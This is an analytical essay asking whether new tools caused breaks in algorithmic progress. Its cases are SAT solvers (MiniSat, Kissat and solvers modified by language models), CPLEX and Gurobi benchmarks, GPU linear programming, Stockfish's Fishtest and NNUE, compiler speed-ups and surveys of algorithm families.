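MiniSat is the best candidate for a tool that caused a jump, because it appeared in 2003, shortly before the gain in 2005. In Biere and colleagues' own results, most of that gain came from MiniSat itself, although they attribute it to preprocessing, which simplifies a formula before the search begins. On the formulas from 2022, the best earlier winner solved 77, and the 2005 version of MiniSat solved 135 without the SatELite preprocessor and 148 with it. On the formulas from 2021, MiniSat solved more without SatELite (141) than with it (118).

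MiniSat introduced better algorithms, including a way of shortening learned clauses, and a closed program with the same algorithms would have scored the same, so the jump isn't evidence that an open code base helped. The benefit of readable code should appear later, once other people have modified it. At least 11 of the 15 winners from 2005 to 2019 used MiniSat or one of its descendants, so it clearly became important. *SAT solving techniques* (2018), a survey of the field, also credits standard benchmarks and easily modified solvers such as MiniSat with making meaningful experiments possible.

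Comparing solvers derived from MiniSat gives some idea of how much its code contributed apart from new ideas. The 2012 version of Glucose, one of these solvers, solved 201 of the 2022 formulas, and the 2016 version solved 208. MapleCOMSPS, whose developers started from Glucose, solved 237 with its 2016 version by alternating between search modes. Open code let them try this idea on a strong solver, but the idea accounted for most of the improvement. Armin Biere's group, which wrote its own solvers, also kept up much of the time. The 2019 version of its solver CaDiCaL solved 266 of the same formulas, while that year's winner solved 245. Developers also adopt ideas from other code bases, so this comparison understates MiniSat's contribution to the field.

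The 2008 gain looks more like the result of good engineering, because MiniSat 2.0 combined preprocessing and search in one program, and the 2005 winner already had both. But RSat had just popularised frequent restarts and the reuse of earlier values, which other solvers then copied. We can't say how much the integration contributed without switching these features off one at a time.

Fleury and Kaufmann switched four techniques on and off in CaDiCaL, a modern solver, using formulas from every competition between 2009 and 2023. They expected each technique to help most around the year it was invented and less afterward, but found no such pattern. CaDiCaL solved 3,764 of the 5,236 formulas with three of the techniques on and 3,753 with all four off. Removing a technique from a solver that has many substitutes for it shows little about how much the technique helped when it was new.

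Proofs and testing are the hardest to assess. Both spread gradually, and neither has a date precise enough to match with Kissat's gain in 2020. Testing probably helps developers combine complicated techniques without introducing errors. The proof requirement could at first hold scores down, because the organisers don't count a formula as solved if the proof takes too long to check. It may also delay a technique until someone works out how to produce proofs for it, and the later gain would then depend on the proof tool as well as the algorithm.

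No jump in the series clearly follows the release of a tool rather than a new algorithm. The strongest jumps have algorithmic explanations, while the tools seem to have affected who could contribute and how quickly ideas spread. Those effects could be large but too gradual to show up as a break in the trend.

### Solvers written with language models

Language models are the newest tool to reach the field. The 2025 winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, came from a process that used several language models to modify Kissat, according to *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution*. It solved 327 of 400 formulas, while an ordinary version of Kissat solved 321. In *CaDiCaL, Gimsatul, IsaSAT and Kissat Entering the SAT Competition 2025*, Biere, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the ordinary version as essentially the one they had entered the year before.

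A lead of six formulas over last year's solver is about an ordinary year's progress. Some of the lead may not come from language models, because the winning team started from a variant of Kissat that already used a different strategy for choosing variables. Sun and co-authors tested another system, AutoSAT, in which language models rewrite a solver's rules of thumb. AutoSAT beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 problem sets, but Kissat on only four.

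SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* explains that the organisers created separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers for 2026. That year's main track winner solved 276 formulas, according to KIT (2026), the university behind the winning parallel solver. The fall from 327 is not evidence about progress, because the formulas had changed. To measure the effect of language models, someone would have to run winners from several years on formulas that none of their developers had seen.

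## Linear and integer programming: speed-up by solver version

Researchers in mathematical optimisation have also compared old and new solver versions on the same machines. A single release in the late 1990s brought a speed-up of more than tenfold, so it matters whether progress stayed faster afterwards.

A linear program asks for the values of some variables that make a total, such as profit, as large as possible within certain limits. Suppose a workshop has 24 hours of labour and 6 sheets of plywood. A desk takes 6 hours and 1 sheet and earns $500, and a bookcase takes 4 hours and 2 sheets and earns $400. With x desks and y bookcases, the problem is to

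maximise 500x + 400y, where 6x + 4y ≤ 24, x + 2y ≤ 6, and x and y are at least 0.

The best answer is 3 desks and 1.5 bookcases, which earns $2,100. A mixed-integer program also requires some variables to be whole numbers. If the workshop can't sell half a bookcase, its best plan is 4 desks and no bookcases, for $2,000. Rounding 1.5 down to 1 earns only $1,900, and rounding up to 2 would take 26 hours, which is more than the workshop has.

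Most integer solvers use branch-and-bound. The solver first solves the problem without the whole-number requirement, then picks a variable with a fractional value and splits the problem in two, here into "at most 1 bookcase" and "at least 2". It solves a linear program for each part and keeps splitting where necessary. The workshop problem takes five linear programs, but real problems can take millions.

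A cutting plane is an extra limit that removes fractional answers without removing any whole-number ones. If we halve the labour limit and add the plywood limit, we get 4x + 4y ≤ 18, so x + y ≤ 4.5. But x + y must be a whole number, so it can be at most 4. With that limit added, the first linear program gives 4 desks, and the solver doesn't need to split anything.

### Twelve versions of CPLEX

CPLEX is a commercial solver that first came out in 1988, according to Bixby (2002), and has handled integer programs since 1991. Robert Bixby founded both CPLEX and its later competitor Gurobi, so he has a commercial interest in the results. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, describes how he recompiled twelve versions of CPLEX and ran them on identical machines. Each version had 30,000 seconds for each of 1,892 models from industry and research.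 For each pair of successive versions, he took the models that at least one of the two solved and calculated the geometric mean of the speed-ups. (As with the old SAT solvers, recompiling leaves out any gains from better compilers.)

| Step | Speed-up | Bixby's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (1991) to 2.1 | 3.1× | — |
| 2.1 to 3.0 (1994) | Nearly 5.5× | A mature dual simplex method for linear programs |
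| 6.0 to 6.5 (1998) | More than 10× | Unused theory added to the solver |
| The eight other steps combined | About 170× | — |
| All eleven steps | 29,530× | — |

The other eight steps average about 1.9× each, although version 6.0 brought little or no gain. Bixby's paper dates version 6.5 to 1998, while his slides for the talk *1000X MIP Tricks* (Bixby, 2012) give 1997/98. A one-year difference hardly affects the comparison of rates before and after.

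The total speed-up is much less certain than the speed-ups between individual versions. Bixby calculated it by multiplying all eleven of those speed-ups and calls it a projection. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Andrea Lodi that compared versions 1.2 and 11.0 directly, with the same time limit. The mean speed-up on 1,734 models was 67.9×.

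An invented case with two models and three versions shows how multiplying the steps can exaggerate.

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 seconds | 100 seconds | 100 seconds |
| B | Not solved in 30,000 | Not solved in 30,000 | 3,000 seconds |

From version 1 to version 2, the comparison includes only model A, which solves 10× faster. From version 2 to version 3, A's solve time doesn't change and B solves 10× faster if we treat its earlier time as 30,000 seconds, so the geometric mean speed-up is 3.2×. Multiplying the two steps gives 32×, but comparing versions 1 and 3 directly gives 10× for both models.

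The direct comparison may instead understate the speed-up, because it counts only 30,000 seconds for model B, which version 1 might have needed a year to solve. Lodi's 1,734 models must also include several hundred that version 11.0 couldn't solve, because it solved only 67.1% of a set of 1,852. If those models were counted as having no speed-up, the mean for the rest would be about 360×. The true average gain is therefore very uncertain, and it may not be a useful number for models that the old version would never have finished.

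### A level shift in 1998

We can check whether the faster pace lasted by converting the speed-ups into doublings per year. Bixby's paper gives exact values for only some of the steps, but these are enough to bound the rates before and after version 6.5. The last two rows of the table use other comparisons. The 2002–2012 row comes from a study that Koch and colleagues cite, and the Gurobi row comes from Bixby (2017), *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*.

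| Period | Versions | Speed-up | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1998 | CPLEX 1.2 to 6.0, steps multiplied | At least 17× | At least 0.6 |
| 1998 | CPLEX 6.0 to 6.5 | More than 10× | 3.3 doublings in one release |
| 1998–2007 | CPLEX 6.5 to 11.0, steps multiplied | At most 170× | At most 0.8 |
| 2002–2012 | CPLEX 8.0 to 12.5, direct | 4.7× | 0.2 |
| 2009–2017 | Gurobi 1.0 to 7.0, steps multiplied | 43× | About 0.7 |

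The jump at version 6.5 was a level shift. The limits in the table allow a lasting acceleration of at most about 40%, and only if versions 4.0 and 5.0 brought no speed-up, but Bixby describes both as significant improvements. If the eight steps without published values were all equal, the rate would have fallen from about 1.0 doublings a year before version 6.5 to 0.5 afterwards.

A direct comparison of CPLEX 5.0 (1997) with CPLEX 8.0 (2002), also cited by Koch and colleagues, found a mean speed-up of about 12× on 758 models. This also suggests that version 6.5 alone could account for nearly all the progress of those five years. However, the models differ from Bixby's, and the choice of models greatly affects the measured speed-up. His 2012 slides give a speed-up of 16.2× from Gurobi 1.0 to 5.0, while his 2017 slides give 9.3× for the same two versions.

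However, the old pace might not have continued without version 6.5. Bixby writes that before 1998 commercial integer solvers sped up only because machines and linear-programming code improved, while their basic integer methods still dated from the 1970s. By his measure, linear-programming algorithms became 3,300 times as fast between 1988 and 2004, or about 0.7 doublings a year, but the standard ones have hardly improved since. Integer solvers kept improving anyway, so the new methods may have replaced a source of progress that was running out.

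The slowdown in linear programming is a better candidate for a trend break than version 6.5. Koch and colleagues found a speed-up of only 9× between about 2001 and 2020, or less than 0.2 doublings a year. The size of the slowdown is hard to estimate because the largest problems benefited most from the earlier progress. In a study of CPLEX from 1997 to 2001, the mean speed-up was 2.3× over 677 models but more than 20× for models with over 500,000 constraints. One planning model with 1.6 million variables took 29.8 days with the 1988 version of CPLEX, 1.5 hours with the 1997 version and 59 seconds with the 2003 version, all on the same type of processor.

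### Why the theory waited thirty years

Ralph Gomory published his work on cutting planes in 1958 and 1960. In 1983 Crowder, Johnson and Padberg added cuts to IBM's commercial solver and solved practical problems that had seemed intractable with ordinary branch-and-bound. Van Roy and Wolsey did something similar with another commercial solver in 1987. Vendors still left almost all of this work out of their products until the developers of CPLEX 6.5 set out to include as much of it as possible.

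Tests of individual features support Bixby's view that old ideas produced much of the gain. His 2012 slides list results for 78 models that CPLEX could not solve before version 6.5: a factor of 33.3 for cutting planes, 7.7 for presolve (simplifying the model before the search) and 2.7 for better choices of which variable to split on. These factors exaggerate the typical benefit because the test included only such models. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that switched off one kind of cut at a time. Removing Gomory's mixed-integer cut, the oldest, hurt performance most.

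Faster linear-programming code is one possible reason for the timing. Each new cut changes the linear program, so the solver has to solve it again. The dual simplex method, which matured in CPLEX in 1994, can do this efficiently by starting from the previous solution. But cuts already helped in the 1983 and 1987 experiments, which used much slower linear-programming code, so the faster code can't have been strictly necessary.

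CPLEX's callable library is the closest equivalent to a tooling release in machine learning. It let programmers call the linear-programming solver from their own programs. Earlier commercial solvers were mostly closed systems, and Grötschel and Holland complained that IBM's was poorly suited to adding constraints during a run. The library was part of the first versions of CPLEX, about ten years before the jump in solver speed. Even if the library was essential to that jump, a test for a break at its release date would have found nothing.

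The library helped people outside the company. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch (2016) report in *Progress in Academic Computational Integer Programming* that Martin started an integer solver in 1994 and had matched CPLEX's performance by 1998, using CPLEX itself to solve the linear programs. So one researcher could build a competitive integer solver in about four years if he didn't have to write the linear-programming part.

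MIPLIB, a public library of test problems, could also have helped by showing vendors which techniques worked on a wide range of models. *MIPLIB 2010* (Koch, Achterberg and colleagues, 2010) dates the library's first two versions to 1992 and the third to 1996. These dates fit a gradual influence, but they don't explain why the jump came in 1998. Opinion on general cuts such as Gomory's also changed around this time. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch recall that researchers considered them useless in practice until Egon Balas and co-authors revisited them in the 1990s.

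Commercial effort explains the date best. According to Gurobi, Ed Rothberg and Zonghao Gu had recently joined CPLEX and implemented the backlog of ideas. Both later helped found Gurobi, so this is a company's account of its own founders. But it explains why so many techniques arrived in one release, while gradual improvements in linear programming or test libraries don't. Most likely, the linear-programming code and the callable library made the work practical, and a decision to assign good people to it determined when it happened. One could test part of this by running version 6.5's cuts and presolve with the linear-programming code from version 1.2.

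### Solvers of 2001 and 2020

To avoid relying on one company's products, Koch and colleagues took the fastest result from several solvers on each problem and called it the virtual best. For integer programs, the old group consisted of CPLEX and Xpress versions from 2000 and 2002, and the new group of CPLEX, Xpress and Gurobi versions from 2019 and 2020. They added other solvers for linear programs and ran everything on the same modern eight-core computer.

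| | Linear programs | Integer programs |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved by both groups within 24 hours | 56 of 60 | 105 of 339 |
| Speed-up from algorithms | About 9× | About 50× |
| Speed-up from hardware | About 20× | About 20× |
| Combined | About 180× | About 1,000× |

The factor of 50 corresponds to 22% a year, or about 0.29 doublings a year. It leaves out every problem that the old solvers couldn't finish, which is the main reason Koch and colleagues think it understates progress. Of the 240 benchmark problems in the 2017 version of MIPLIB, 149 were too hard for any old solver to finish in 24 hours, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds on those 149.

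We could include the unsolved problems by counting each as if the old solver had finished at the time limit, but then the speed-up depends on the limit. On the 2017 problems, Koch and colleagues get a speed-up of 37× with a one-hour limit and 335× with a 24-hour limit. Counting each unsolved problem as ten times the limit, a common scoring rule, raises the 24-hour figure to 1,647×. They therefore report the speed-up and the number of newly solvable problems separately, which seems right.

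Other features of the comparison favour the new solvers. Developers have tuned them heavily on MIPLIB problems, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge. The new solvers could also use eight processor cores, while the old integer solvers could use only one, so some of the 50× speed-up comes from the extra cores.

To estimate the hardware gain, Koch and colleagues timed a part of CPLEX that seems not to have changed between versions 7.0 and 12.10, since both versions took the same number of steps on every problem. Slides by Koch, Berthold and colleagues for a talk of the same title give the timings for 16 problems. The mean time was 1,146 seconds on an 870 MHz Pentium III and 56 seconds on the modern computer, a gain of about 20×. When other work kept all the modern computer's cores busy, its mean time rose to 121 seconds and the gain fell to about 9.5×.

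The same test is a rare direct measurement of a tool's effect, in this case the compiler's. Developers presumably built versions 7.0 (2000) and 12.10 (2019) with very different compilers, but the two versions took 55.6 and 55.8 seconds on the modern computer. Nearly two decades of better compilers made no measurable difference to the speed of this code, which depends heavily on memory.

Even a much faster computer would have let the old solvers solve few more of the hardest problems in two hours, because only 14 problems took them between 2 and 24 hours. Koch and colleagues also point out that better algorithms now reduce the benefit of extra cores. Better algorithms shrink the branch-and-bound search, while extra cores are most useful when there is a large search to divide among them. In the SAT time-leap experiment, by contrast, new solvers and new hardware reinforced each other.

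### Linear programming on GPUs

As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used GPUs. GPUs work best on dense matrices, but the matrices in linear programs consist almost entirely of zeros. The simplex method is also hard to divide among many cores, because each step depends on the one before. Interior-point methods, the main alternative, are easier to divide but must solve a large system of equations at every step.

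In 2008 researchers published zib03, a linear program comparable in size to energy-system models, with 29 million variables and 104 million non-zero entries. The first solution, in 2009, took 139 days. The interior-point method took 56 hours per step and needed at least about 256 GB of memory. The non-zero entries take up only about 1.25 GB, at 12 bytes each, so most of the memory was needed for solving the equations.

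First-order methods avoid solving these equations. Suppose the problem is to minimise cᵀx subject to Ax = b, with lower and upper limits on each variable. One such method, the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, repeats two updates:

new x = x − τ × (c − Aᵀy), with each variable then moved back inside its limits

new y = y + σ × (b − A × (2 × new x − x))

Here y contains a dual value for each constraint, and τ and σ are step sizes. Apart from simple additions, each round only multiplies the matrix A and its transpose by a vector. A GPU can calculate thousands of entries in these products at once. PDLP, which a group including Google researchers introduced in 2021, adds rescaling, restarts and adaptive step sizes, and GPU versions followed from 2023. Huang and colleagues now list GPU acceleration among the main recent advances in solvers.

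The drawback is that first-order methods may need many thousands of rounds, and progress can become very slow when a user wants an accurate answer. On an ordinary processor, that often makes them slower than interior-point methods. A GPU can reverse the order by making each round much cheaper, as in these invented times for one large problem:

| Method | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Interior-point | 500 seconds | 400 seconds |
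| First-order | 2,000 seconds | 100 seconds |

Changing only the hardware gives a 1.25× speed-up, changing only the method makes the solver four times slower, and changing both gives a 5× speed-up. Averaging over the two orders of making the changes, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for image networks, attributes the whole 5× to the hardware and none to the algorithm, even though the GPU would have given only 1.25× without the new algorithm. Bixby's approach of running every version on one ordinary machine would record the switch to a first-order method as a slowdown.

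The required accuracy also affects the comparison. Integer solvers need a basis, an exact corner of the allowed region from which the simplex method can restart after each split. Interior-point and first-order methods don't produce one directly, so the solver needs an extra step called crossover, which is essentially a simplex calculation and hard to run in parallel. For zib03, Koch and colleagues first obtained an optimal basis in 2021, twelve years after the first solution.

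A GPU solver can therefore find an approximate answer much faster and still save little time on an integer program. Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University maintains the benchmarks that the field uses for independent comparisons. *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks*, a website that plots his results, lists a separate test for finding a feasible point, which doesn't require a basis. Times from that test don't belong in a historical series like Bixby's, because his times included crossover whenever an interior-point method solved a linear program.

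## Chess engines, compilers and surveys of many algorithms

Chess engines, like SAT and integer solvers, still run decades after their release, so anyone can play old ones against new ones on the same computer. In early 2013 Gary Linscott created Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that tests each proposed change to Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, over many thousands of games. Developers use Fishtest only to find out which of their ideas work. It doesn't make the engine itself run faster, so any gain in strength from it has to come from better research.

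### Why an engine needs so many test games

Programmers measure an engine's strength in Elo points. If one player's rating is d points above another's, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Only differences matter, so ratings are comparable only within a group of players who have met, directly or through common opponents. Elo rises roughly with the logarithm of computing power. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) finds that steady gains in chess and four other fields required exponential growth in computing power, which explains 49% to 94% of the improvement. Ratings are therefore a poor measure of software progress unless every engine runs on the same hardware.

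Most changes to a mature chess engine shift its rating by only a few Elo points. A 2-point gain raises the new version's expected score against the old one from 50% to 50.3%. If 64% of games between equal versions end in draws, a 1,000-game test has a standard error of about 6.6 points, too large to tell a small improvement from a small mistake. Detecting the 2-point gain 80% of the time takes about 85,000 games, or nearly four months on one processor core at two minutes a game.

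### Stockfish before and after Fishtest

For *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*, Hair took 57 versions of Stockfish, roughly one a month from late 2012 to the end of 2016, and played each against every other 100 times on identical processors. He later added versions up to April 2017. The last column of the table converts Elo points into doublings of compute at 70 points per doubling, a rate taken from a comment on the post *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021).

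| Period | Gain in Elo points | Equivalent doublings of compute |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to March 2013 | 7 in half a year | 0.1 |
| March 2013 to March 2014 | 206 | 2.9 |
| March 2014 to March 2015 | 99 | 1.4 |
| March 2015 to March 2016 | 73 | 1.0 |
| March 2016 to March 2017 | 96 | 1.4 |

This is the clearest case so far of a sudden speed-up soon after the arrival of a research tool. Each rating has a 95% margin of 6 to 9 points, so chance in the games can't explain a gain of 206 points. Most of the extra progress came in the first year, which looks like a level shift. The later pace of about 90 points a year may also have been faster than before, but the record is very short.

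Hair's series begins only half a year before Fishtest, and whether Stockfish improved faster afterwards depends on the starting version. The development version of December 2012 was 32 points weaker than the September release. Stockfish gained about 14 points a year before Fishtest if measured from the September release, but about 175 if measured from the December version. The later pace is six times as fast as the first rate and slower than the second.

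*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) finds that the best chess programs improved by about 50 points a year over four decades, and that faster hardware accounted for roughly half of this. Software therefore contributed about 25 points a year, and Stockfish later improved at three to four times that rate. But the two figures come from different kinds of matches. Hair tested Stockfish versions only against each other, and a commenter on Christiano's post warns that such matches overstate gains. According to another forum member, Hair also used the same time limit as Fishtest's longer tests, so he was measuring almost exactly what the developers had been optimising.

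The strongest rival engines, Houdini and Komodo, seem to have nearly kept up with Stockfish. Participants in Hair's forum thread describe their progress as close to Stockfish's and say the three shared first place in early 2017. However, the rivals are a poor control group for testing whether Fishtest alone caused the speed-up. Hair's blog post *Stockfish Progression* says that ideas found with Fishtest affected other engines too, and by then their developers also had good automated testing tools. TensorFlow users are a poor control group for PyTorch for the same reason.

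Stockfish changed in other ways at the same time. Development moved into the open on the code-sharing site GitHub, and in the 2013 forum thread *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing* one developer hoped the openness would attract more talented people. Fishtest began with up to six computers. By the time of Hair's blog post, more than 900 developers and testers had contributed ideas for over 15,000 tests and more than 600 years of processor time, or about two weeks of processor time per test. Much of the apparent effect of the testing method may therefore come from extra people and donated computing power, although the tool made the donations useful.

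There is good evidence for a surge in 2013 but much weaker evidence for a lasting trend break. The ratings also don't distinguish the effect of the testing system from the effect of the volunteers who came with it.

### Neural networks in 2020

Stockfish's strength rose sharply again in August 2020, when its developers added NNUE, a small neural network that evaluates positions. The Chessprogramming wiki bases this finding on Fishtest matches of 40,000 games. The gain came from a new method seven years after Fishtest was introduced, so fitting one line to Stockfish's ratings from 2013 to 2021 would wrongly credit Fishtest with part of it.

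Matches on fixed hardware also understate the computing power this method requires, because they count only what each engine uses while playing, not what developers used to train the network. According to Stockfish's announcement of version 16, the training draws on data from Leela, another neural-network engine. Efficiency figures for distilled language models leave out training in the same way.

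Version 16's announcement also says that Fishtest could by then use tens of thousands of processor cores. According to Stockfish's announcement of version 17, that version gained up to 46 Elo points on version 16. The same announcement says that version 17 can analyse a game at least six times as fast as version 14 at about the same quality. This comparison is more informative, because draws make Elo gains harder to get near the top. The two versions came out a little over three years apart, so speed doubled at least 0.8 times a year. Testing capacity had grown enormously since 2013, but this rate is not evidence that progress sped up with it.

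### Adapting to bigger computers

Christiano divides progress in chess into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Hair held hardware fixed, which removes the effect of bigger computers but not of software adapted to them, since a developer may choose a method because modern machines have the memory or speed for it.

Christiano proposed measuring the third factor, adaptation, with two matches. In the first, a new engine runs on an old computer, and the experimenter reduces its compute until it just beats the old engine. In the second, an old engine runs on a modern computer, and the experimenter increases its compute until it catches up with the new one. Suppose the new engine needs 1% of the old computer's power, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new computer's power. Software would then have improved 100-fold for the old task and 10,000-fold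 for the new one, and Christiano would attribute the difference to adaptation. Measuring transformers against LSTMs raises the same problem.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8 has a rating of about 3,400 under tournament conditions and would still reach about 3,000 with the computing power of a 1997 desktop. That year, IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. The post estimates that Stockfish 8 would play at Kasparov's level on a desktop available in 1994. So a large part of the progress in chess software doesn't depend on modern hardware. In the SAT experiment, by contrast, which new solver performed best depended on the computer.

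Adaptation to newer chips is unlikely to explain the 2013 surge. Hair's processors were about eight years old by 2017 and he used one core per engine, so an engine version that relied on newer chips would have gained little in his matches.

### Compilers and Proebsting's law

Fishtest contributes only through research, while a compiler also speeds up programs directly. A compiler translates source code into processor instructions, and an optimising compiler looks for a faster set of instructions that does the same job. In 1998 Todd Proebsting claimed that advances in compilers double the speed of typical programs only every 18 years, or about 4% a year.

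Proebsting derived his law from two estimates. Programs run about four times as fast with the compiler's optimisations switched on, and compiler research had been going on for about 36 years. A fourfold speedup is two doublings, so each doubling took about 18 years. Scott (2001) notes in *On Proebsting's Law* that Proebsting chose the constants to echo Moore's law, under which chip capacity doubles every 18 to 24 months.

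Scott tested the claim on two standard sets of programs. Optimisation made programs that mostly use whole numbers 3.3 times as fast on average, and scientific programs 8.1 times as fast. He puts these gains at 2.8% and 4.9% a year over the 45 years since 1955. The scientific figure is less reliable, because the slow and fast versions came from different compilers. Both figures may also be too low. Scott acknowledges that even with optimisation switched off, his compiler for the whole-number programs used some techniques that the earliest compilers lacked.

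Neither derivation of the law can show that compilers improve steadily, though people often take it to mean that. Each measures one ratio and spreads it over an assumed number of years, so the result would be the same if all the gain had come in a single decade.

*On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a blog post that shares Scott's title, compares old and new compilers more directly. It reports timings on one computer for a graphics library compiled with versions of LLVM from 2010 and 2020. Proebsting's law predicts a speed-up of 1.5× over that time. The newer compiler's code ran only 10% to 20% faster in most tests and slightly slower in a few. At this rate, the speed of compiled code would take roughly 50 years to double. Compiling with optimisation took about twice as long with the newer version. The test is informal, and the library's author had already tuned the code by hand, which leaves a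 compiler less to improve. But the result agrees with the CPLEX timings, where newer compilers made no measurable difference.

These figures may understate what compilers contribute. *Moore's Law of Code Optimization* (2015) repeats the objection that some compiler optimisations later move into hardware, where they count as progress in chips. Scott also cites the computer scientist Bill Pugh, who argues that optimisation matters most when it lets programmers use convenient languages without losing much speed. Comparisons of running times don't capture that benefit, which is the one that would affect research.

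Under Proebsting's law, compilers improve by about 0.06 doublings a year, about 25 times slower than Ho and colleagues' estimate for language models. Gains that small would never show up as a trend break in the machine learning data. But the law describes mature compilers for ordinary processors, and software for GPUs had more room to improve. In the NanoGPT speedrun, one PyTorch upgrade gave 0.13 doublings, which would take more than two years at Proebsting's rate.

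### How often algorithms jump without a new tool

A jump soon after a release looks significant only if jumps are otherwise rare. The broadest count of jumps is in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021), which uses 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 papers to trace 113 families of algorithms. A family contains all the exact methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. An improvement counts only if it lowers the rate at which the worst-case number of operations grows with the size of the problem, for example from n² to n.

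On average, an algorithm family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. About half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because a new method replaced one whose running time grew exponentially with problem size. Sherry and Thompson contrast these large, infrequent steps with the smooth progress of hardware.

One example is the problem of finding the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, took about n³ operations. Researchers cut this to n², then to n log n, and in 1982 to n. For a list of a million numbers, that is a trillionfold reduction in operations in five years. No further improvement of this kind followed. Any programming tool that happened to come out in the late 1970s would appear to have greatly sped up progress on this problem.

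Grace's survey, by contrast, found mostly smooth progress on the scale of years in SAT solving, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Go programs improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year, and the largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year. But she measured whole programs and records, which combine many separate improvements with steadily faster hardware. Within SAT solving, individual problems often went from unsolvable to easy in one step.

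The number of separate improvements behind a series therefore matters a lot. Suppose two fields both average one doubling a year, with improvements arriving at random and no measurement error. An analyst compares the two years before a release with the two years after it.

| Source of progress | Typical chance difference between the two periods |
|---|---|
| One improvement of 4 doublings every four years | 2.0 doublings a year |
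| 25 improvements of 0.04 doublings every year | 0.2 doublings a year |

In the first field, the rate could easily rise or fall by two doublings a year without any change in the research. Better measurements wouldn't remove these swings, because progress itself is uneven.

Chess lies between these cases. Engine ratings rose steadily for decades, but they also jumped around 2006, 2008, 2013 and 2020. The first two jumps came from Rybka, whose author kept the code private. Such jumps are hard to measure. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* counts the 2008 jump as equal to about four years of ordinary progress on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. According to Grace, the association switched to faster computers at the same time, which added 120 points to the average engine. On another list, which kept its hardware the same, Rybka 3 was about 100 points above its predecessor,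 or two years of ordinary progress. Grace also found that the top engines on a third list all lost about 200 points at once in 2012, presumably because the organisers had changed their method. This apparent drop is as large as Stockfish's gain in the first year of Fishtest.

If a field has a jump every four years on average, at random times, the chance of at least one in the two years after any given date is 39%. Suppose an analyst initially gives a 25% chance that a tool causes jumps, and assumes that such a tool always produces one within two years. Seeing a jump should raise that 25% to only about 46%. The same observation is stronger evidence where jumps are rare. In the 1970s, the best decade for which Sherry and Thompson give a figure in their text, 34% of known algorithm families improved, so a given family had about an 8% chance of improving in any two years. Seeing an improvement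 in one of those families would raise the 25% to about 81%.

Both calculations assume that the analyst picked the release in advance. Machine learning has so many candidate releases that almost any jump would follow one of them closely.

Sherry and Thompson's rates don't transfer directly to machine learning, because they left out approximate methods and didn't count gains from running the same work in parallel or on a GPU. They also found that improvements became less frequent after the 1970s, a period when programming tools got much better. That is only weak evidence against an effect of tools, because researchers can often prove such improvements on paper, and some of the algorithms had already reached the theoretical limit.

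The timing of a trend break is stronger evidence that a tool caused it when there is a specific account of how the tool helped. Grace quotes a 2013 email from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, about AlexNet, which got about 15% of test images wrong when its competitors got 25% wrong. He credits very efficient GPU code, which let the team train a model in about a week on one machine and spend eight months trying variations. LeCun wasn't on the team, but the arithmetic supports his explanation, since eight months would have been enough for only three runs in a row if each had taken ten times as long.
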